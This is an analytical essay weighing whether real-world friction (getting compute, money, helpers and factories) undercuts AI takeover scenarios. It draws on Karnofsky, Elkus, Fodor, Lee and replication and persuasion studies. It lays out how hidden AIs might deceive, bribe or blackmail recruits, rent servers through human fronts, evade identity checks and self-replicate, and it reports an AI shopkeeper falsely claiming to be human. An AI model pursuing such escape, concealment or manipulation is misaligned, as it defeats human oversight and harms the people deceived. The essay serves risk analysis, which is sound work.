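# Real-World Friction as an Objection to AI Takeover Scenarios

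## What do the critics say takeover stories leave out?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. A takeover need not involve human extinction, though people who argue about AI risk often treat the two as the same. The usual argument for worrying about either is that developers might build AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, and that such systems could win if they turned on people.

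These critics mostly question whether an AI could take over, rather than whether it would want to. Even a clever, hostile AI would have to get computers, find people to work for it, develop weapons, keep factories supplied and build robots. Each of these tasks takes time, tends to go wrong and gives people a chance to notice. The usual term for these difficulties is friction, which covers anything that makes a plan slower, more expensive or less reliable in practice than on paper, such as breakdowns, delays, missing knowledge and other people's resistance.

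### Friction, from war to AI

The term "friction" comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote in *On War*, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He argued that people who have never seen a war cannot tell where the difficulty lies, because no single obstacle causes it. Small mishaps add up until the army falls short of its goal.

Adam Elkus applied the idea to AI in his 2023 New Atlantis essay, *AI Can't Beat Stupid*. He complained that in stories where a bodiless AI uses the internet to persuade, bribe and blackmail its way to power, only the humans meet friction. The programs never run into serious difficulty, least of all in getting people to cooperate, although they depend on people for every physical act.

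Elkus's main example is Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which Putin planned largely alone and in secret. To learn who would fight and who would collaborate, he relied on networks that his secret services had set up in Ukraine. Informants, spies and senior officers each passed upward what the next person wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin, so he attacked on false information even though he commanded a state and an army. Elkus also gives smaller examples. Uber and Lyft drivers banded together to trick the software that managed them into raising fares, and American public health bodies could not get the public to wear masks, despite their enormous expertise.

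These cases make it hard to believe that intelligence alone secures obedience, but they are imperfect comparisons for a takeover plan. A mask campaign needs nearly everyone to comply, whereas a conspiracy can pick its helpers. Putin's trouble came from being one isolated man among frightened subordinates, and a plan run by many copies of an AI might avoid that problem, though identical copies could also share a mistake. Friction also hinders the defenders, since a government that cannot get people to wear masks may struggle to get every data centre switched off. Elkus concedes that his objections do not decisively refute the scenarios. He objects that their writers include human folly only when it helps the AI.

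### Karnofsky's scenario

Elkus criticized stories that gave fairly little detail. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later turned to AI risk, offered a more detailed one in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes. He takes the AIs' motive as given, supposing that for some odd reason humans keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. He uses "defeat" to mean that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody.

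Earlier stories, above all the philosopher Nick Bostrom's in *Superintelligence* (2014), give the AI abilities far beyond any human's. These lead to a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead so large that nobody can stop its holder from doing what it wants. Karnofsky tries to do without such abilities. His AIs are roughly as capable as people and can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer, so their advantage comes from their numbers.

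Karnofsky gets the numbers from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. On his assumptions, training the first such system takes about 10^30 computer operations, and running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the computing power used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. That agrees with his "several hundred million" and equals about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the total would fall to about 30 million, still far more than any army employs. The calculation also assumes that the computers, or the money to rent an equal number, will be available once training ends. Karnofsky expects the money to be easy to get, since the copies can do paid work.

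In the story, the developer then uses its copies of the AI to earn money and to find ways of running more copies on the same hardware. Other firms adopt them, and AIs begin advising on company decisions and operating cars, robots and perhaps military drones. Apart from scattered incidents, they behave well because they are waiting for a chance to act together, much as would-be rebels avoid doomed uprisings. But most of their servers are in a few places, which people could attack or shut down. So they need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters," a property safe from shutdown where they can run servers, do research and build things.

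In these stories, the AIs get people to help them by deceiving some, blackmailing others, and promising a third group good treatment after the takeover. The AIs give these people inventions and instructions for making money. The people then rent servers and buy land in their own names, so that officials see only human owners. The AIs might instead exploit security holes at the company that runs them and use its servers for their own ends while appearing to do their ordinary work. They might also make a deal with a government.

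Once they have a headquarters, the AIs earn more money, such as by trading in financial markets, and buy more computers and factories. They develop weapons (Karnofsky mentions biological ones) and build robots, or get human manufacturers to build robots with hidden controls. Outsiders can see that something is accumulating resources but not how dangerous it is, and they may hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. When the headquarters is strong enough, AIs around the world join it in an offensive. In Karnofsky's variant for a more cautious world, people run very few AIs, so a single escaped system finds plenty of computers with little competition for them, and multiplies.

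Broken into steps, all this amounts to a series of things that the AIs must get from somebody else.

| Step | What the AIs must obtain | From whom | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run many copies | Computing power | The developer, cloud companies, owners of hacked machines | An owner notices odd use and switches the machines off |
| Secure a headquarters | Land, electricity, servers | Sellers, utilities, perhaps a government | An official asks who is behind the purchase |
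| Earn money | Customers, trading accounts | Firms, banks, markets | A bank freezes the accounts |
| Recruit allies | Labour, access, silence | Employees, officials, executives | They refuse, cheat or talk |
| Develop weapons | Materials, laboratories, test results | Suppliers, laboratory staff | Experiments fail or take years; a supplier reports an order |
| Build robots | Factories, parts, skilled workers | Manufacturers and their suppliers | Parts run short; the robots keep breaking |
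| Attack together | Action at the same moment in many places | AIs that other companies run | Some do not join, or they warn people |

### Four effects of friction

The friction listed in the last column can cause delay, add cost, create dependence on others, or bring exposure, which is the chance that carrying out a step reveals the plan to people who could stop it. Each hurts a takeover plan only if some further condition holds, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does.

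Delay matters if somebody uses the time. A cell culture that takes three weeks to grow won't grow faster because the experimenter thinks faster. But Karnofsky's AIs are patient, and waiting three weeks may not hurt their chances at all if nobody suspects anything. The wait hurts their chances a great deal if the developer is about to replace them with a newer model, or if investigators are already at work.

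Costs are an obstacle only when income runs short. Karnofsky imagines a "virtual economy" of AIs at least as large as the human one. A wasted factory would be a nuisance to an AI with those resources, but it would end the plan of a single escaped copy running on stolen server time.

Dependence is the effect Elkus cares about most. It is dangerous for the AI when a helper can refuse, cheat or blunder and the AI cannot easily find another. An AI could easily find someone else to rent it a warehouse, but very few people can repair the machines that print advanced chips.

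Exposing a takeover attempt requires someone who understands the evidence and is willing to act on it. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would respond in time, since civil wars and revolutions also give warning and still break out quickly.

A planner can often trade one difficulty for another. Hiring more people shortens the work but adds people who might talk. Secrecy lowers exposure, but in Putin's case it also kept out the advisers who might have corrected him. Replacing human workers with robots removes the dependence on them, but building the robots takes time. So a critic who shows that some step is slow has not yet shown that the plan fails, because the planner may be able to accept the delay. A proponent, meaning someone who finds the takeover argument plausible, has to show that the remedies work together, since a remedy for one difficulty may make another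 worse.

### The critics and what they concede

James Fodor made an early version of the case in 2022, in reply to Karnofsky, Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another well-known proponent. He thought all three moved too quickly past practical questions, such as whether more thinking would speed up science, whether an AI could build new weapons soon after designing them, and where it would learn to manage large numbers of people. In Yudkowsky's story, for example, an AI quickly gets from mail-order proteins to a microscopic factory. Fodor wanted proponents to study these problems in detail, but he did not claim they were impossible to overcome.

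*A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, considers what happens after a transformative AI (TAI) wins. It points out that people run the power grid and make the chips, so an AI that killed them would destroy what keeps it running. The post allows that an AI might learn to do this work itself, but it would have to test that ability before killing everyone or risk its own survival.

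In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (2024), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee compared doom stories to films. In *The Imitation Game*, a film about the mathematician Alan Turing, about six people design, build and operate the machine that breaks German wartime codes. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and hundreds more built the machines in several factories. Lee thinks takeover stories understate the number of people involved in the same way. He also expects many separate AIs instead of one, so a person threatened by an AI could turn to another for help. Karnofsky had already argued that a balance of power among AIs protects nobody if the AIs side with each other. Whether they would depends on their motives, and Lee, unlike the other critics, doubts that most AI systems will have goals of their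 own.

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill every human if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that this would be very hard but not out of the question. Critics still complain about missing practical detail. In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, urged people who predict Dyson spheres (vast structures that collect a star's energy) soon after AI research is automated to think harder about what building one takes.

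Apart from Lee's doubts about goals, these critics accept for the sake of argument that the AI may be hostile and as intelligent as the story requires. They deny that intelligence turns into physical power quickly, cheaply and without anyone noticing, though none of them proves that it can't.

Karnofsky could accept much of this and still hold his position, because he calls his scenario speculative and offers it as a set of examples. If one route to a headquarters fails, the AIs try another. He worries about a huge, coordinated population with human-level skills, whatever it does first. He compares it to a vast number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, since those people would also need someone or something on Earth to do physical work for them. But he is right that blocking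 one route leaves the others open. The friction objection is strongest when it concerns things every route needs, such as electricity, working chips and somebody or something to maintain them.

### Four end states

The amount of friction also depends on what the AI is supposed to achieve, and the debate often confuses four different outcomes.

The least demanding scenario is an AI that survives outside its developer's control, with copies running on computers the developer cannot switch off. It needs servers, some income and perhaps a few helpers. Such an AI might be a serious criminal nuisance for years without governing anyone.

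An AI takeover requires lasting power over people, but the AI could still depend on their work. People under its control could keep running power stations and chip factories, just as people under human dictators do.

Cotra, debating Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems with the mines, factories and robots to keep growing their own population even if every human died. Companies could build this infrastructure peacefully without an AI takeover, and an AI could take over long before the infrastructure existed.

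Extinction comes last, and Cotra thinks an AI would have to be self-sufficient to carry it out in full. The argument from AI Impacts partly supports her. It shows that killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI that still depends on people, but that would deter only an AI that cares about surviving.

Because these outcomes differ, some of the critics' arguments count against extinction but not against takeover. If an AI cannot maintain a power grid alone, it has a reason to keep people alive, but that is no reason to expect people to stay in charge. RAND's question about killing every last human also leaves takeover open. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI has no need to hurry once people have lost control for good. It could set one part of the population against another, or have a few people make weapons on a false pretext,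 and it would have billions of years to do so. This answers the objection that people who are still free to hide and organise are difficult to kill, but only by assuming that the AI has already got through the steps in Karnofsky's scenario, beginning with the computers.

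## Could an AI obtain and keep the computers it needs?

A large AI model is a file of numbers (its weights), and it does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable machines. Those machines are servers full of accelerators, chips designed to do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia makes most of them, and the industry often measures computing power in units of its H100 chip. Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them can hold that model with some memory left over for running it. A model ten times as large needs at least eight such servers, with fast connections between them.

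If an AI wanted to run where its developer could not switch it off, it could rent servers, buy them, take over someone else's, or have a data centre built.

### The price of 1,000 copies

Renting is the quickest way for an AI to get computers, because the machines already exist and their owner keeps them powered, cooled and repaired. Many providers rent them out. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* drew its advertised prices from 34 providers. Brokers have also appeared, including Ornn, which, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*, finds data-centre capacity for startups that want short contracts.

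The price of running 1,000 copies of a large model depends on how many chips each copy needs. One server handles many requests at once, so it is easiest to define a copy by its output, as the work one person does in the same time. *Compute as People*, a post by the blogger caseymilkweed, uses the prices AI companies charge and the cost of running the chips to estimate that half an hour on an H100 does the work of one hour of expert labour. On that estimate, 1,000 copies working day and night need 500 H100s, or 63 servers. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the customer pays for 4.38 million chip-hours.

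| Rental price | Per chip-hour | 500 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $12.0 million |
| H100, implied price, late November 2026 | $2.95 | $12.9 million |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $15.5 million |
| H200, implied price, late November 2026 | $6.88 | $30.1 million |

The November prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory, which a very large model might need.

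The number of chips is much less certain than the price. Karnofsky assumed that a copy needs 10^14 operations per second. An H100 performs at most about 10^15, so 100 chips would be enough and the cost would fall to $2.6 million. If each copy instead needed its own server, the AI would have to rent 8,000 chips for about $207 million. The blogger's figure also covers only tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* has the same limitation. It estimates 7 million digital workers by comparing the amount of text that OpenAI's models process with the amount a person reads, thinks and writes in a day, but a worker who can do only some parts of a job may not be able to hold it.

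The $13 million rent comes to $1.48 an hour per copy. A copy that found paid work for one hour in ten could cover its rent by charging about $15 for that hour.

Competition would make it harder for an escaped AI to earn money. AI companies legally sell the same kind of labour to anyone at the prices used in the blogger's estimate, so customers have little reason to pay an unknown supplier more. The AI would have to find work that customers still hire people to do at human wages, or turn to crime. It could probably get the money either way, but low running costs alone would not make a thousand copies rich.

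In 2026 an AI might also have trouble finding machines at any price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H200 rents up 160 per cent since January and H100 rents up 35 per cent. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server in early September and found none, though the top of the local market later that month was only 87,000 yuan. An AI renting servers in such a market would have to worry about every renewal. If it lost them for a month, it might keep its weights by having stored them elsewhere, but it would lose its income and its copies' unfinished work.

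### Would the seller be suspicious?

The customer in this example would use a tiny share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global total at about 20 million H100s or their equivalent, so 500 would be one part in 40,000. OpenAI used only a little over a tenth of the total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers and to firms running models that anyone can download, so wanting 63 servers is not unusual in itself.

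To a seller, however, a $13 million account is large enough to deserve some attention. When a customer in China wanted 16 H100 servers for three months, about a quarter of the number in the example, Shanghai Metals Market reported the request as market news without naming the customer. People in the trade may notice that someone wants a lot of chips without knowing, or much caring, who it is.

Governments have begun to push sellers of computing capacity to pay attention to who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, according to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*. In November 2026 the department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Until then, it had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export controls, according to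 WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 H100s. Suppliers should also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

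The rule would be a clumsy defence against an escaped AI. It was written with Chinese companies in mind, 500 chips is only two thirds of its threshold, and it doesn't cover a customer whose owner on paper is American. It does give sellers a reason to find out who is behind an obscure company, which would be a problem for an AI unless a real person were willing to be named. Banks and payment companies also have their own checks, which raise a similar problem.

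An AI could keep each account small by scattering its copies among many providers, but it would then have more contracts to renew and more checks to pass. It would also lose the fast connections that a very large model needs between its servers. Smaller models are easier to scatter, so the systems that could hide most easily are probably also the least capable.

### Owning the machines, or taking someone else's

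An AI that bought its own hardware would no longer depend on a rental company, but it would have to take over the work that company did. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* lists a large upfront investment, electricity, maintenance and upgrades among the burdens of ownership. The price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, rose from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 to $16,000 in the autumn of 2026. Five hundred of them would have cost $4.3 million at launch and would cost $8 million now. Large technology companies protect themselves with long-term supply agreements, which a new and unknown customer is unlikely to get.

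The machines then need power and maintenance. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 500 of them need up to 350 kilowatts, not counting the rest of each server or the cooling. No household connection supplies that much. The buyer needs commercial premises, an agreement with a power company and a technician who can replace failed parts. Thousands of ordinary firms manage this, but an AI that does so depends on several suppliers and at least one person who regularly enters the room, instead of on one company that rents out computers.

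Building a data centre multiplies these difficulties. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia blamed the shortage of computing power on limited electricity and grid capacity, scarce memory and other components, and too little chipmaking capacity. Even the richest companies have to wait for these. Construction is also hard to conceal, and may soon become harder in Malaysia, where the trade minister wants data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. An AI could realistically build only through an organisation that already had money, staff and political standing. It would therefore be more likely to build late in a takeover, when it wants a base it can keep control of.

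An AI that takes over other people's machines pays no rent and needs no identity, and this route most resembles ordinary malware. But a typical malicious program is small, runs almost anywhere and can stay on a home computer for years because the owner barely notices it. A large model needs one of the comparatively few machines with enough memory, and it uses that machine heavily. At November's price, the owner of an eight-chip H100 server loses about $570 for each day it earns no rent. Few such servers stand idle in a shortage, so the owner, or a customer paying for the machine, soon has a reason to investigate. The owner can also wipe the server at any time for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as routine maintenance.

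Theft might still work for short periods, or on machines whose owners are careless. An AI might also use stolen servers to earn enough to rent legitimate ones, but it would then face the identity checks involved in renting.

### What AI systems have managed in tests

All of this assumes that an AI could do the practical work, which researchers have been testing since 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with new problems. The team, from the testing organisation METR, built four simple agents, which are language models with tools for acting on a computer, and gave them 12 relevant tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but the researchers warned that their tests could not rule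 out success by the next generation of models.

Copying itself was the first part of the task that AI systems managed. OpenAI's o1 model failed both of the company's main replication tasks, but *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested made a running copy of themselves in the laboratory. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on an earlier experiment of the same kind, accepted that the system had copied its weights and changed its approach after errors, but judged that it still fell short of METR's standard. An AI that copies itself onto a machine provided by the experimenter does not have to find a seller, pay for the machine or deal with its owner.

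The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers more of the sequence. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. Some of the tasks, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider, involve the checks discussed above. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

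The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on the new machines and keeping their access. This is some evidence against the idea that paperwork would stop an AI, since the models had the least trouble with the early, bureaucratic steps.

The institute still considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing, so a score of 60 per cent across separate tasks does not mean a 60 per cent chance of escaping. The institute also had no evidence at that point of models trying to replicate without instructions.

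In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group, released a test of the later steps, in which AI models faced a chain of computers with weaknesses that the researchers had planted. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, models broke into a machine, transferred their own files and started a working copy, which could then attack the next machine. Palisade called this the first demonstration of the whole process. The models tested included several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026).

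Outside experts were less alarmed. One told Live Science's readers, in effect, to worry first about criminals who use AI agents to automate familiar attacks. Another, in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that malware has copied itself for decades and that the machines contained planted weaknesses. He still thought this was probably the first time an AI model had copied itself onto a new server in this way. The result makes it hard to argue that models cannot install themselves on unfamiliar machines. It provides much less evidence about whether they can stay there, which was the other weak point in the institute's tests and matters most to an AI with a long-term plan.

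### How much is a foothold worth?

A proponent can accept nearly all of these difficulties and reply that the AI needs few computers to start. One eight-chip server costs about $207,000 a year, which a modest criminal business could afford, and runs 16 copies on the blogger's estimate. If each server earned enough to add another every six months, one would become 64 in three years. Those 64 would run 1,024 copies, slightly more than the 1,000 in the example. Once copies exist in several places, shutting down one machine leaves the others running, as the researchers in Euronews' account also say.

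Critics answer that an AI surviving on rented machines is still very far from governing anyone, and the figures support them. To have a tenth of the world's computing power, roughly OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, the AI would need 2 million H100s. Reaching that number would take 12 more doublings from the example and cost about $52 billion a year at November's price, and nobody rents on that scale anonymously. On the blogger's estimate, even the entire world stock of 20 million chips would run only 40 million copies. Karnofsky's scenario has 300 million, but it assumes much more powerful hardware than exists now.

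A foothold also loses value with time. The escaped AI has the weights it left with, while developers keep releasing better models and selling their labour at falling prices. To keep up, it would have to train a successor, which takes far more computing power than running a few copies. It could download someone else's newer model, but it couldn't be sure that model shared its goals. An AI running on rented servers would therefore gain less from being patient than the AIs Karnofsky describes.

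The argument that a small foothold is enough is stronger when the AI does not need to grow. An AI doing the work of a thousand tireless experts could carry out a great deal of research, fraud or persuasion. Whether that threatens anyone's control depends on what it could get people to do and what weapons it could use. Friction in the computer market makes it unlikely that an escaped AI could quietly become as large as a major AI company, but it does not settle whether a smaller one would be a threat.

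The easiest way for an AI to get that much computing power is to stay inside the company that developed it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of fast AI progress, expects a leading company to be able to run about a million copies by the end of 2027, thinking at 50 times human speed, on 6 per cent of its computers. That is 50,000 times as much thinking as the 1,000 rented copies could do, even if the models were equally good. The forecast may well be too early, but even a large error would not close the gap. An AI inside such a company doesn't have to pay rent or satisfy a seller, and the company's own engineers replace broken parts, but the company can also switch it off.

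## Could an AI get enough people to work for it?

An AI cannot carry a box or sign for a delivery. Until robots can do that kind of work, an AI must get people to do it by hiring them, fooling them, frightening them or winning them over. Fodor doubts that an AI could recruit people in these ways on a large scale.

### Fodor's argument

He begins by doubting that robots will soon match the range and delicacy of human movement, because fine motor control has proved extremely hard to engineer. An AI would therefore need people for most physical tasks.

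Fodor argues that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler owed their power mainly to their followers, whom they won over with their presence, speeches, skill with people and past achievements. An AI that communicates by text or video has no obvious way to inspire such devotion. It could use a human front man, but it would then depend on him to keep its followers loyal.

An AI might instead use bribes and threats to get people to work for it. Fodor replies that successful leaders did not rely mainly on these, and that a government can freeze an AI's money. If the AI held its own territory, other countries could blockade or sanction it. Like Elkus, he cites Putin's difficulties.

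Fodor also doubts that an AI would know how to manage people. Humans learn this over years of dealing with each other, and plenty of intelligent people never become good at it. He doesn't see why or how developers would train an AI to manipulate crowds, and he objects to writers who simply define an advanced AI as having the skill.

### Employees, accomplices and front men

The doubt that an AI would have the skills to persuade people has held up worst. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including arguments, sales pitches and negotiations, and they talk with millions of people. Experiments now show that they have picked up some ability to persuade.

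Fodor's examples of leadership are also unusual. Napoleon needed men who would risk their lives for him, but most organisations ask for much less. An electrician who wires a building for a company does it for the pay and may not know who owns the company. An AI could hire people in the same way, and many of the jobs in Karnofsky's scenario, such as looking after servers or assembling parts, could be done by workers who don't know who they are working for.

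Loyalty matters more when an AI cannot get what it needs by paying people or keeping them ignorant. An official who overlooks a suspicious purchase, or an engineer who keeps quiet about hidden controls in a robot, takes a serious personal risk. A bribe might persuade such a person, but they may later sell the secret to someone else. A blackmail victim has a lasting reason to go to the police. An AI could combine bribery and blackmail with persuasion, so it does not need to lead as Napoleon did, but these methods seem better suited to a few individuals than to a crowd.

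Relying on a human front man is a weakness, though not always a fatal one. Many people in history have held power through an official ruler without any title of their own. Some lost everything when the ruler stopped listening to them, but this didn't always happen. An AI could also use several front men who don't know about each other, so that no single defection would end the plan, though it would still have to manage each of them.

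A government can freeze an account holding the AI's money only after somebody connects the account with the AI, so freezing accounts is a good way to stop a plan only once people have discovered it. Until then, the AI's main problem is finding real people willing to put their names on its accounts, the same problem it has when renting computers.

### Bletchley Park

In Understanding AI, Lee draws a comparison with Bletchley Park, where Turing's ideas mattered because a large organisation could carry them out. By the end of the war, Britain had dozens of the codebreaking machines known as bombes, and hundreds of women operated them. Turing had to teach his methods to other mathematicians and make the machines simple enough for newly trained staff to use.

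The example overstates how many people an AI would need, because much of the work at Bletchley was calculating, sorting and filing, which software now does. An AI could assign those jobs to copies of itself. It could not do the same for the people who built and repaired the machines. (How many workers a whole economy run by AI would need is a much larger question.)

Bletchley also gives proponents some support, because thousands of people kept its secret for about three decades. Most of them knew only their own part of the work. But they were working for their own country, in a war they wanted to win, under a law that punished anyone who talked. Even so, one of them, John Cairncross, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union. An AI could easily divide the work in the same way, but it would need a substitute for the patriotism and the law.

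### Cortés and his allies

Some proponents answer the point about numbers with cases in which a very small force won by using other people's forces. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, or 600 according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook account. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so about 1 per cent of his force was Spanish. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule.

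Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him, and later through a puppet. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, again with local help. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better technology and to diplomatic and strategic cunning, which he thinks they gained from experience. He suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of practice at conquest. He also says he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

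The usual objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlán as Spanish arms and strategy. In Peru, smallpox had killed an emperor and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, which helped start the civil war he exploited. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that even an empire with a tenth of its former strength would have dwarfed either Spanish expedition. But an empire that loses its ruler and most of its people may be unable to organise resistance, so its strength may fall by much more than its population. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said he had since read more history and his overall opinion had not changed.

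However much disease contributed, the conquests are good evidence that a small group can win with unreliable helpers. Some of Cortés's allies deserted him halfway through. Pizarro's puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards also fought each other. They still won, although they did not fully control Peru until 1572.

Cases like that of Cortés are weaker evidence about how an AI would find its first helpers. Cortés arrived with several hundred armed men, and he destroyed his ships so that they could not leave. His men let him fight, take hostages and show possible allies that he was worth joining. An AI might have thousands of loyal copies, but none of them could physically fight.

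Kokotajlo suggests a scenario that avoids this problem, in which one human faction with AI advisers defeats another and the advisers end up as the real rulers. The faction supplies the soldiers and money, so the advisers do not have to recruit anyone. But they still have to turn their influence over the faction into control of it, and Kokotajlo says only that they "somehow" manage this.

### How persuasive are AI systems?

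The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments conducted with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. They compared the changes in rating with those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

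The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
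| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two more 4-hour sessions, practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | Instructions to argue with information | 13.9 |

In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

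The AI systems won mostly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. An AI that wanted to deceive people in writing would benefit from this. It might have less of an advantage by phone or in person, which these experiments did not test.

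In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence over the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

A takeover plan would require much more from people than 21 pence, and they would usually need to stay persuaded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who rated the policies a second time, after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When participants in the fourth experiment received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on their gifts. An AI could keep talking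 to the same people, but the researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

An AI could look for people who are more willing to help than the average person in the experiments. If one person in a thousand would agree to help with something plainly criminal, an AI could find a hundred accomplices by asking 100,000 people. It would also have sent incriminating messages to the 99,900 people who said no. The AI could avoid most of this exposure by making the request sound ordinary, for example by presenting it as a job offer.

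### AI systems as employers

AI systems have already hired people. Most of the public evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI models by giving them real businesses to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an early trial with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the model lost money and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their cost. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) adds that it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs concluded in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its agents were "clearly not ready" to manage businesses alone.

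The office shop improved with newer models and better tools. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared and that the business had expanded to New York and London. But customers could still manipulate the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded a similar vending machine to give away its entire stock. In The New Atlantis, Elkus had suggested a black comedy in which hucksters cheat an AI that is trying to cheat people.

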